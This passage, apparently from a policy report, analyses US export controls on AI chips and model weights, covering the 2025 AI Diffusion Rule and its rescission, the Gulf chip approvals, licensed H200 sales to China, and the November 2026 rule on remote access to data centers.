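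This condition did more than the NVEU ceilings to control frontier training. With 320,000 H100s, an NVEU would have had enough hardware in 2027 to complete 10^26 operations in nine days, but the condition did not allow it to use them for such a training run.

The rule allowed fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, with up to 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 10^26, equal to the control threshold. A company could therefore do a large part of a frontier model's development in a capped country if it had done the original training elsewhere.

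The annex did not restrict access to finished models over the internet, or the rental of chips for running models. Its ban on renting chips for training started at the control threshold, so an unlisted company in Beijing could in principle rent an approved site's chips to train a commercial model using 9 × 10^25 operations. BIS could prohibit this as a condition of an NVEU's authorization, but had promised not to impose further requirements on UVEUs when approving them.

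Approved companies could store controlled weights in capped countries only at sites owned or operated by companies from the United States or the partner countries. An American cloud company could therefore host a frontier model in Muscat and run it for local users, but an Omani company could not do so at a site it both owned and operated, even with NVEU status.

Any site storing these weights had to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the company had to restrict that interface to narrow functions such as answering users' requests. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each could be extracted in six months at about 127 kilobytes per second, so this condition would have affected most ordinary connections.

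### The control on model weights

BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It explained how to count these operations. In a simple network, each parameter requires two operations when the model processes a piece of data and another four when training corrects the model, which gives:

training operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of training data

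A model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Developers sometimes train one model on text generated by another, which can transfer much of the generating model's ability at a lower cost. BIS tried to prevent them from using this method to escape the control. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data and, if the other model was closed, the operations used to train it. For example, if a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations supplied a fifth of the training data for a new model trained with 2 × 10^25, the new model would count as having at least 1.1 × 10^26 and would be controlled.

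Published weights were exempt. BIS said that no open model was known to have passed 10^26 operations and that, for now, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. Models built from open ones were also exempt if the additional training stayed within certain limits. BIS gave one of these limits as 2 × 10^25 operations in its explanation and 2.5 × 10^25 in the control list. The effective threshold could also rise as open models improved. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model, since a thief would have little reason to steal it.

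The AIA exception allowed transfers of controlled weights to partner-country companies' sites in most of the world, if those sites met the requirements of the three delayed security paragraphs. BIS would presume denial of license applications for transfers to recipients from capped or embargoed countries.

A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on controlled chips. BIS treated the servers as part of a factory and the weights as the factory's product. If a Brazilian company used H100s to train a frontier model in São Paulo, it would have needed a US licence to send the weights to Argentina, even if no American had worked on the model.

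The controls on chips, sites and models depended on one another. Without a control on weights, a developer could train a model in Texas and copy the file to any country, so the location of the chips would matter much less. If only weights were controlled, companies in capped countries could assemble large clusters and train frontier models at home, and the control would not apply until they tried to move the weights.

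The control on weights also partly covered remote rental of chips in the United States. A Chinese company's American subsidiary could rent a cluster in Virginia without an export licence for the chips, but it would need a licence to send the finished frontier weights to Beijing. BIS warned cloud companies that such customers were a red flag, and that a provider could be liable for helping them if they exported the weights without a licence. The control would not have stopped the company from leaving the weights in Virginia and using the model from China.

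### The case for the rule

BIS mainly argued that any export of frontier AI, even to an ally, adds some risk of theft or diversion. It again cited the chips that Chinese companies had bought through foreign subsidiaries. A worldwide requirement would let the government see where large quantities of chips were going and attach conditions before delivery. The argument was even stronger for model weights, because a thief can send copies around the world at once and nobody can recall them.

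BIS also wanted time to understand each generation of models before it spread, because it expected the models to make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and develop biological or chemical weapons. But it accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. BIS created the authorizations to allow this growth while keeping the largest share of computing power in the United States and countries it trusted.

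The AI developer Anthropic supported the framework but wanted a lower limit for purchases without a licence, because it was concerned about smuggling. Thirty apparently unrelated buyers could each acquire 1,700 H100s, or 51,000 in total, in a year without a licence. BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company, which would stop one owner from using thirty subsidiaries to get around the limit, but only if exporters could identify the owner.

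### The objections

Nvidia criticized the rule on the day of its release, arguing that it would weaken American companies and restrict technology already common in gaming computers. The second point was only partly right, because BIS had extended an existing exception to let most countries receive gaming chips, even powerful ones, without a licence. The worldwide licence requirement did affect Nvidia's data center chips, which earned the company far more than its gaming chips.

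Oracle, a large American cloud company, warned that customers in capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Supporters of the rule replied that Huawei and other Chinese companies could not yet make enough advanced chips for their own market. They were probably right about 2025. But BIS had published no quotas beyond 2027, and a government planning data centers for the next ten years might still prefer a supplier whose exports did not depend on them.

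Microsoft supported the rule's security requirements but objected to its limits on quantity in countries such as Poland, India and the Emirates, where customers needed to know that they could expand. BIS answered that a published three-year schedule made supply more predictable. This was true for an NVEU, but a company relying on ordinary licences could not know how much of its country's allocation other buyers would use, and a UVEU's limit depended on how fast it built elsewhere.

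The European Commission objected to the rule's division of EU member states. Chips could go to a data center in Berlin without a licence, while one in Warsaw, in the same single market, came under the cap. BIS said it had chosen partners whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies would use AI to advance shared interests. It did not explain why Poland, a NATO member, failed this test while Ireland, which is outside NATO, passed. Governments could negotiate a doubled allocation, but Poland would still have faced a cap that did not apply to Germany.

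Analysts also questioned whether a threshold of 10^26 operations was a good measure of danger. A week after the rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model with open weights. By BIS's formula, the main training of its base model had taken about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. BIS had called computing power only a reasonable proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures. Developers with large clusters can use efficient methods too, so the biggest training runs may still produce the most capable models, but some models trained below the threshold might also be dangerous.

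The cost of compliance was another weakness. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 800 more submissions, again at about half an hour per application. This estimate left out the work of bringing a foreign data center up to FedRAMP High. Smaller buyers could avoid these costs by staying under 1,700 chips a year, and the largest American cloud companies already ran systems at this level for the US government. The burden would have been heaviest for medium-sized companies in capped countries, which also faced the most conditions.

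BIS issued the rule before taking public comments, but invited them until May. The docket had 67 comments by the end of that period (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### The decision not to enforce it

The government had begun to prepare for the new authorizations. The notice *New BIS License Types C76* gave exporters separate codes to enter in the government's electronic filing system for shipments to UVEUs and NVEUs.

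On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule would have become binding, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status". It did not discuss the security annex or the control on weights, although Microsoft's position suggests that some companies could have accepted the annex without the caps.

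BIS promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule and issued guidance the same day. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the guidance covered the diversion of chips, the use of Chinese AI chips and the use of American chips to train AI models. It included no new system for approving data centers.

The rule's text stayed in the regulations, and the annex was still in CustomsMobile's copy on 26 August 2026. During that time, a company sending 5,000 H100s to Warsaw without a licence was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the licence requirement. Exporters to the Gulf were in an even stranger position, because BIS had replaced the 2023 licence requirement for chips like the H100 with the worldwide one it was not enforcing. They could not tell from the regulations which requirement BIS expected them to follow in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi.

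## Approvals negotiated country by country after May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled a plan for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The rule had capped chip exports to the Emirates. With the rule set aside, the US government approved large AI sites in the Gulf by making agreements with each government and then licensing individual companies. It also negotiated terms for selling certain chips to China.

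### The Abu Dhabi campus

The plan calls for 5 gigawatts of data center capacity on 10 square miles, starting with 1 gigawatt. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would be the largest for AI outside the United States. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip, needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. The full campus could therefore run about 2.5 million of them.

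G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is building the site. The first big project there is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 (2025) says it is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said 200 megawatts were planned for 2026 (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

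The two governments published only an outline of the conditions. American companies would operate the data centers, and only "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" would have access to the computing power. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments would work together on know-your-customer checks, which establish who is renting the chips. The Commerce Department did not explain who would approve a cloud provider or which customers the provider would have to refuse. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to "robust US security standards" but does not name any.

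Besides its security commitments, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, according to the White House. Press reports at the time described a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, but the Commerce Department's announcement gave no number.

### Licences for G42, Humain and Microsoft

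The agreement did not itself permit any shipments, and G42 waited six months for approval. In November 2025 the US government authorized G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

By Nvidia's figures, each of these chips performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Running at 40 percent of that speed, 35,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days. (A GB300 module contains two such chips, so the amounts would double if the department was counting modules.)

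The approvals were large compared with the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule. A GB300 is fastest at 4-bit arithmetic, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, so 35,000 of them total about 2.1 billion. That is nearly three times what the rule would have allowed a whole capped country to receive under ordinary licences over three years. It is also about a third more than a company with National VEU status could have had in one country at the end of 2025, although that ceiling would have risen past 2.1 billion by spring 2026.

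Microsoft had received licences for the Emirates two months earlier. Its president, Brad Smith, said they covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, on top of 21,500 the company had accumulated there under earlier licences. If Microsoft was comparing 16-bit speeds, 60,400 A100s are equivalent to about 7,500 GB300s.

The Commerce Department made the G42 and Humain approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance. It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still unsettled. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the specific security conditions to Bloomberg.

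Humain has since made plans that probably exceed its first approval. In October 2026 it announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is enough for about 42,000 GB300s. Humain intends 50 of those megawatts for an unnamed US customer. BIS may well know who the customer is, but the public can't tell whether it is a bank running a chatbot or a developer training a frontier model.

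### From licences to a list of approved companies

In July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for certain recipients in the Emirates. The Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country out of group D:4 and into A:5, the group for close partners. BIS kept the requirement for AI chips in general, but exempted three kinds of recipients:

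- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

An exporter can use the exemption only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list. Microsoft can therefore bring 5,000 GB300s into Abu Dhabi without a licence, but it would need one to sell 400 of them to an Emirati bank. If the bank only rents them over the network, it probably isn't an end user, because it never receives a chip. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to confirm that each party is approved and to continue their usual end-use and sanctions checks. BIS noted that the approvals do not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744.

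The July rule sets no limit on the number of chips and no security standard or reporting duty specific to data centers. It also doesn't tie the approvals to particular sites. Under the 2024 program, BIS would have approved a data center by name and location. In the new table, the address column is blank for G42 and Core42, and there is no address column for the US companies. G42 could open a second campus in another emirate without asking BIS to approve it. The companies may have accepted stricter terms in private, but the regulation doesn't include them.

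Under the regulation, the approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. BIS explained that the two companies would have to apply again if they had not become "U.S. companies" by then, but it did not say what becoming one would involve.

Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, each of which could block a Data Center VEU application, have no formal role. BIS also announced, without giving a reason, that it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

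BIS expects the changes for the UAE to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. The number is small because a single licence can cover thousands of chips.

Saudi Arabia received no such list. BIS confirmed in the July notice that, apart from the special case of the UAE, it was enforcing its worldwide licence requirement only for destinations where the October 2023 rule had already required a licence. Saudi Arabia was one of those destinations, so Humain's suppliers still needed licences.

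### The American AI Exports Program

For countries without a special agreement, the administration created a program to promote American AI abroad. President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 in July 2025 to invite groups of companies to assemble "full-stack" packages. Each package combines chips and servers with data services, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, runs the program.

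The order requires each group to name the countries it wants to sell to and to describe, in general terms, who will build, own and operate the data centers. It also requires measures to secure the AI models and systems, and compliance with US export controls. It does not set a security standard for the buyer's building, limit the number of chips or require a list of the buyer's customers. The buyer does not apply, so US officials learn about its data center mainly from the companies that hope to supply it.

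Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, US officials present selected packages to foreign buyers. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists faster export licence review and priority for federal credit among the benefits. A supplier of AI chips to Egypt, which is in D:4, would therefore still need a licence but could expect an earlier answer. BIS could use that licence to impose any conditions it wanted on the Egyptian site, as it did for Humain.

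ITA received 78 proposals during its April to June 2026 submission period, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). ITA promised to review them all.

### Licensing Nvidia chips for China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. The main chips were Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory, and AMD's MI325X. BIS put the policy into its regulations in January 2026.

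Case-by-case review is available for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 scores 15,832, and the MI325X comes in just under the limit at about 20,900. A GB300 is far above it. The policy also sets a limit on memory speed, which BIS had left out of its October 2023 thresholds. An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- **Volume.** Shipments of a product to China can total no more than half of the amount sold to US customers. The exporter must certify that US buyers have enough supply and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from them.
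- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must check each product's performance before export.
- **Customers.** The buyer must have export compliance procedures, including customer screening, and may not use the chips for military purposes.
- **Remote use.** A buyer that rents out computing power must have procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access.

The policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for the same chips when they are sent to China from another country. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to go to the United States for testing before it goes to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the stop in the United States lets the government collect its share through a tariff when the chips arrive. A legal analysis on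 JD Supra describes a semiconductor tariff introduced alongside the BIS rule.

Some of these conditions are easier to enforce than others. A laboratory can establish whether a chip is an H200, and customs records show how many have left the country. But the laboratory tests the chips before they reach China, where BIS needs the government's cooperation to inspect a data center. To enforce the limits on customers and remote use, BIS depends largely on what buyers tell exporters. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns that exporters can be liable if their certifications turn out to be false.

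Members of Congress resisted the policy from the start. At a hearing in January 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for his AI Overwatch Act, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The bill would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years.

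Export licence applications are normally confidential, so for most of 2026 the public did not know how BIS was applying the policy. On 19 November Mast published the records under a power in the Export Control Reform Act. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. The applications covered six months from December 2025, and the intended buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026).

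If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined 16-bit speed would be about five times that of the chips approved for G42 and Humain together in November 2025. The volume condition would require a company shipping that many of one product to supply about 1.76 million units to US customers. The approvals were a large change from October 2022, when BIS began to presume it would deny a license for even an ordinary processor going into a Chinese supercomputer. The approved chips could make up nearly 600 supercomputers under that rule's definition if their matrix units are counted.

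The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) stressed that BIS had approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. That designation mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not bar export licences, so the approvals did not necessarily break the policy's conditions. But they make it harder to be confident that the chips will stay out of military use. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible fronts for chip smugglers in some sales.

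By then Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending 25 October but had no plans to send more. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000, so many of the approved chips may never have left the United States.

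### How the negotiated conditions compare with the general rules

The 2024 data center program and the AI Diffusion Rule each applied a single procedure to all companies in the same position. The table compares both with the later approvals.

| | Data Center VEU, October 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Gulf approvals, 2025 and 2026 | Chip sales to China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | An interagency committee and BIS, in a letter to each company | BIS, by regulation | The US government, in talks with governments and companies | BIS, by regulation and in each licence |
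| Are they public? | The topics are, but the letters are not | Mostly, in a detailed annex | Only in outline, though BIS has published the names of approved UAE recipients | The criteria are, but the licences are normally confidential |
| Who checks | BIS, through twice-yearly reports and visits | BIS, plus an accredited outside assessor every year | BIS, by methods it has not published, with help from the UAE government | A US laboratory for the chips, and mainly the exporter for the customer |
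| What happens on breach | The committee can suspend or revoke the approval | The same | No published procedure specific to the deals | Liability for false certifications, and possible refusal of later licences |

BIS can impose the ordinary penalties for export violations in all four cases, including fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and deliberate violations are crimes. But BIS must prove a violation to impose a penalty, and nobody outside the negotiations knows exactly what G42 or Humain promised. If Humain failed to report a customer, an outsider could not tell whether its licence required the report.

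In practice, the US government's strongest response to a breach in the Gulf is to stop the next delivery. This works well while a site is growing. At the end of 2025, G42 had approval for 35,000 chips, enough for about a third of the 200 megawatts planned for 2026, so it still needed many more. The threat weakens as the campus fills up, because the United States has no practical way to take back chips that are already running. The general programs would have had the same problem, but the January 2025 annex would have given BIS more warning because an independent assessor would have visited every year.

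### The case for bargaining

Supporters of negotiation can point out that it produced approvals for two Gulf companies within six months, and that by July 2026 ten named companies could receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence. Under the 2024 program, by contrast, BIS is not known to have approved any foreign data center, and it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Still, six months is not much shorter than the timeline planned under that rule, which would have aimed for a decision on a Universal VEU application in 30 days, followed by 180 days' notice for each new site. For companies in the UAE, the new 30-day procedure should be faster than either.

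Bargaining also lets the United States ask for things that a general rule could not reasonably require. The UAE promised investment in American data centers, and G42 and Core42 had to become US companies or apply again. The UAE's support in the war with Iran also counted in its favour. BIS cited it in the July 2026 notice, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the new treatment as a reward. But a government that trades chips for military help or investment may have less to offer in exchange for better security at the data centers. In July BIS gave the UAE nearly everything at once, though with an expiry date for the two Emirati companies.

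The argument for promoting adoption of US technology is that countries will build AI data centers anyway, and that the United States is safer if they use American chips and follow American security rules. Soliman's Middle East Institute memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), argues that setting these standards now gives emerging markets a reason to choose US technology over Chinese alternatives. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, similarly defended the H200 policy by arguing that controlled sales to China would strengthen the American technology industry.

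Hancock, in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026), describes the Gulf states' AI plans as a huge bet on Nvidia, now complicated by turmoil at the company after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. This dependence gives Washington influence for as long as the Gulf has no good substitute for Nvidia's chips. The argument that dependence brings influence is weaker for China, whose government wants to replace American chips and can use imported ones in the meantime.

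### The case against it

The deals are hard to judge because their conditions are secret. The Commerce Department may have imposed stricter conditions on G42 than the January 2025 annex would have, or much weaker ones. BIS has good reasons to keep a building's layout and the details of its defences confidential, but it can publish the standard a site must meet without revealing either, as it did in the annex. The conditions may stay secret, since the China records became public only after a committee chairman who opposed the policy decided to release them.

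Negotiated standards are also uneven. An Omani operator that wanted to match G42's security to seek similar treatment could not find out what G42 had agreed to do. A Saudi ministry needs a licence for chips that an Emirati ministry can receive without one, although neither government has published a security standard that would explain the difference.

Special treatment for named companies invites suspicion as well. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called on the Commerce Secretary to testify. There is no public evidence that the investment influenced BIS, but BIS could have answered the criticism more easily if it had judged MGX by published criteria.

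The most serious objection to the deals is that they could move frontier AI development abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule barred approved companies from training the largest closed models in capped countries without permission, and it kept American companies with Universal VEU status from putting more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one of those countries. Under that limit, a company would have needed roughly 14 gigawatts worldwide to place a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The July 2026 rule contains neither restriction, so that rule would not stop OpenAI or xAI from training its next model in the Emirates.

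The Commerce Department said the campus would serve users within 2,000 miles, which suggests that the companies will mainly run finished models there. The UAE's promise to finance equally large sites in the United States would also limit how far the campus shifts the overall balance of computing capacity. But neither prevents a developer from training models on the campus, since a cluster built to answer questions from users in India can also be used for training. Even a company that only runs models in Abu Dhabi may have to store the weights of its best ones there.

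## The November 2026 rule on remote access to data centers

Before November 2026, a Malaysian company that owned 5,000 H100s could rent all of them to an AI developer in Beijing without a US licence. The headquarters test did not apply, because the Chinese customer never received a chip. A new section of the EAR, § 744.24, has required a licence for rentals on this scale since 19 November 2026.

### Why BIS did not treat rental as an export

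BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS gave its 2009 view in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a company's question about how the rules apply to it. The conclusion follows from the legal definition of an item, which does not include computing power.

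The opinion mattered little for AI in 2009, when BIS had no special controls on AI chips. After BIS introduced such controls in October 2022, the opinion meant that Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy. Once a training run is over, a developer needs to keep only the model's weights. A developer can download the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing over a 1-gigabit-per-second line in about four and a half hours.

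### Chinese companies on rented chips

Most of what the public knows about these rentals comes from journalists who read procurement records or spoke to people involved. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had sought access to restricted chips through American cloud services. Shenzhen University, for example, had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon account. At $3 an hour per chip, that would rent eight chips for about seven weeks.

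Later reports described much larger rentals. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their luggage. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to bring the finished model back to China. In November 2025 the Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought the chips.

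The Financial Times reported that month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. In December 2025 it described a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka, run by the Japanese company Datasection, with Tencent as the main customer.

All of these customers would have needed a licence to buy the same kind of chips, and BIS generally reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. But the reports do not show that the rentals broke US law, and the companies that commented said they followed the rules.

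The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is different because it concerns the chips themselves, not rented access to them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. If so, they were smuggled, and a rule on rental would not have addressed that.

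### Customer checks, a warning and two bills

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would have had to collect names, payment details and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks.

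The proposal relied on emergency economic powers and would mainly have given the government information. It would have applied to Amazon's data centers in Virginia and Frankfurt, but not to an independent operator in Malaysia. The duty to report AI training came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

BIS tried a different approach in May 2025, on the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, by issuing guidance on how existing end-use controls might apply to AI training. It warned exporters that they may need a licence if they know that a cloud company will use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Starting such work on chips already delivered could also require a licence. A Chinese company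 training a general chatbot could keep renting chips, since an operator would rarely know whether the model also had a military user.

The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS authority over remote access itself, including a Chinese company's use of a cluster in Virginia. The House passed a version in September 2024 that died in the Senate, and passed another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The November rule instead relies on BIS's existing powers over exports, reexports and transfers of chips, so it doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States.

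### What § 744.24 requires

Under the new section, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if it knows they will be used in a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Computing power is significant above 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster.

The control covers chips in 3A090 and computers in 4A090. It also covers products that contain the same kind of chips but that BIS classifies elsewhere, for instance because of their encryption. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

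The control also applies if a data center changes how it uses the chips after delivery. Suppose a Norwegian operator received 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rents 700 of them, or 11.1 million TPP, to a developer in Beijing. In March 2027 it agrees to rent the developer another 100, bringing the total to 12.7 million. The change in use counts as a transfer within Norway even though no server moves, and the operator needs a licence for it. The same would be true if the operator had bought the servers second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export.

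The section also covers "indirect" access. If the operator rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore and knows, in the broad legal sense, that the reseller will pass them on to the Beijing developer, the operator needs a licence, as it would if it rented to the developer directly.

Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the rule either. A product made abroad is normally outside the EAR if US-origin controlled parts make up only a small share of its value, an exemption known as *de minimis*. Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't rely on the exemption for covered US-origin items when there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

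The rule also applies to the approved companies in the United Arab Emirates, whose special treatment does not override part 744. G42 can receive GB300s in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but it would need a licence to supply Alibaba with more than 12 million TPP from them.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is less strict than a ban. The table shows how the controls now apply to a Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 H100s for ordinary commercial work.

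| How the company gets the computing power | Is a licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| It imports the chips into China | Yes | Case by case if they come from the United States and meet the January 2026 conditions, otherwise a presumption of denial |
| It puts them in its own data center in Norway | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| It rents them from a Norwegian company in Norway | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Case by case |
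| It rents them from an American company in Virginia | No | None |

The second and third rows involve the same amount of computing, so that amount does not easily explain the difference between them. A rental is easier to end, since the operator can shut the customer out in minutes, and that may justify more leniency. But a developer that has completed its training run loses little when its access ends.

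### Existing customers and recommendation systems

To keep serving these customers, data centers that were already over the threshold when the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Filing an application by that date is not enough. The EAR generally give the government up to 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline. A separate provision gives qualifying shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

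BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that select the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media user sees next. BIS argues they "do not pose the same national security threat". Without the exemption, an operator in Frankfurt might have needed a licence to help a Chinese shopping site rank shoes for German customers.

The exemption is unusual because it depends on what the chips compute. Suppose ByteDance rents 5,000 H100s in Johor to recommend videos, then uses 1,000 of them at night to train a language model. The operator needs a licence for the second use but not the first, and the two look much the same from outside the servers. The technical difference is also shrinking, since companies increasingly build recommendation systems with the kind of neural network that underlies language models. An operator relying on the exemption will probably ask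 the customer for a contractual promise about how it will use the chips, and may have little other evidence of what they are used for.

### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so an operator can provide 757 of them without exceeding the threshold. One more brings the total to 12,000,656. Those 758 chips are about half of the 1,493 H100s needed to meet the October 2022 definition of a supercomputer, if the performance of their matrix units counts.

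At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of their peak speed, 757 H100s perform about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second, or 2.3 × 10^24 operations over 90 days. The next table shows how long the same chips would need for some well-known training runs. The figures for the models are calculated from published sizes, except Grok 4's, which the research group Epoch AI estimated.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 757 H100s |
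|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 4 years |
| A model at the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights | 10^26 | More than 10 years |
| xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | About 53 years |

The first figure seems slightly optimistic compared with DeepSeek's records. The company reported using 2.66 million H800 chip-hours for the main training of V3, and H800s calculate as fast as H100s in AI work. The same training would take almost five months on 757 chips.

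The threshold therefore rules out training a near-frontier model from scratch at one site without a licence. Leading developers now rarely publish the size of their training runs, but few people would expect a 2026 flagship model to have needed less computation than Grok 4. A Chinese developer can still train a model like the DeepSeek model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, if it accepts a longer training run.

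A company can do more with rented chips if it already has a base model. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with further training on 512 H800s, about two-thirds of what the threshold now allows. A company could train its base model in China, on Chinese chips or licensed American ones, and then rent chips in Malaysia for the further training without anyone needing a licence for the rental.

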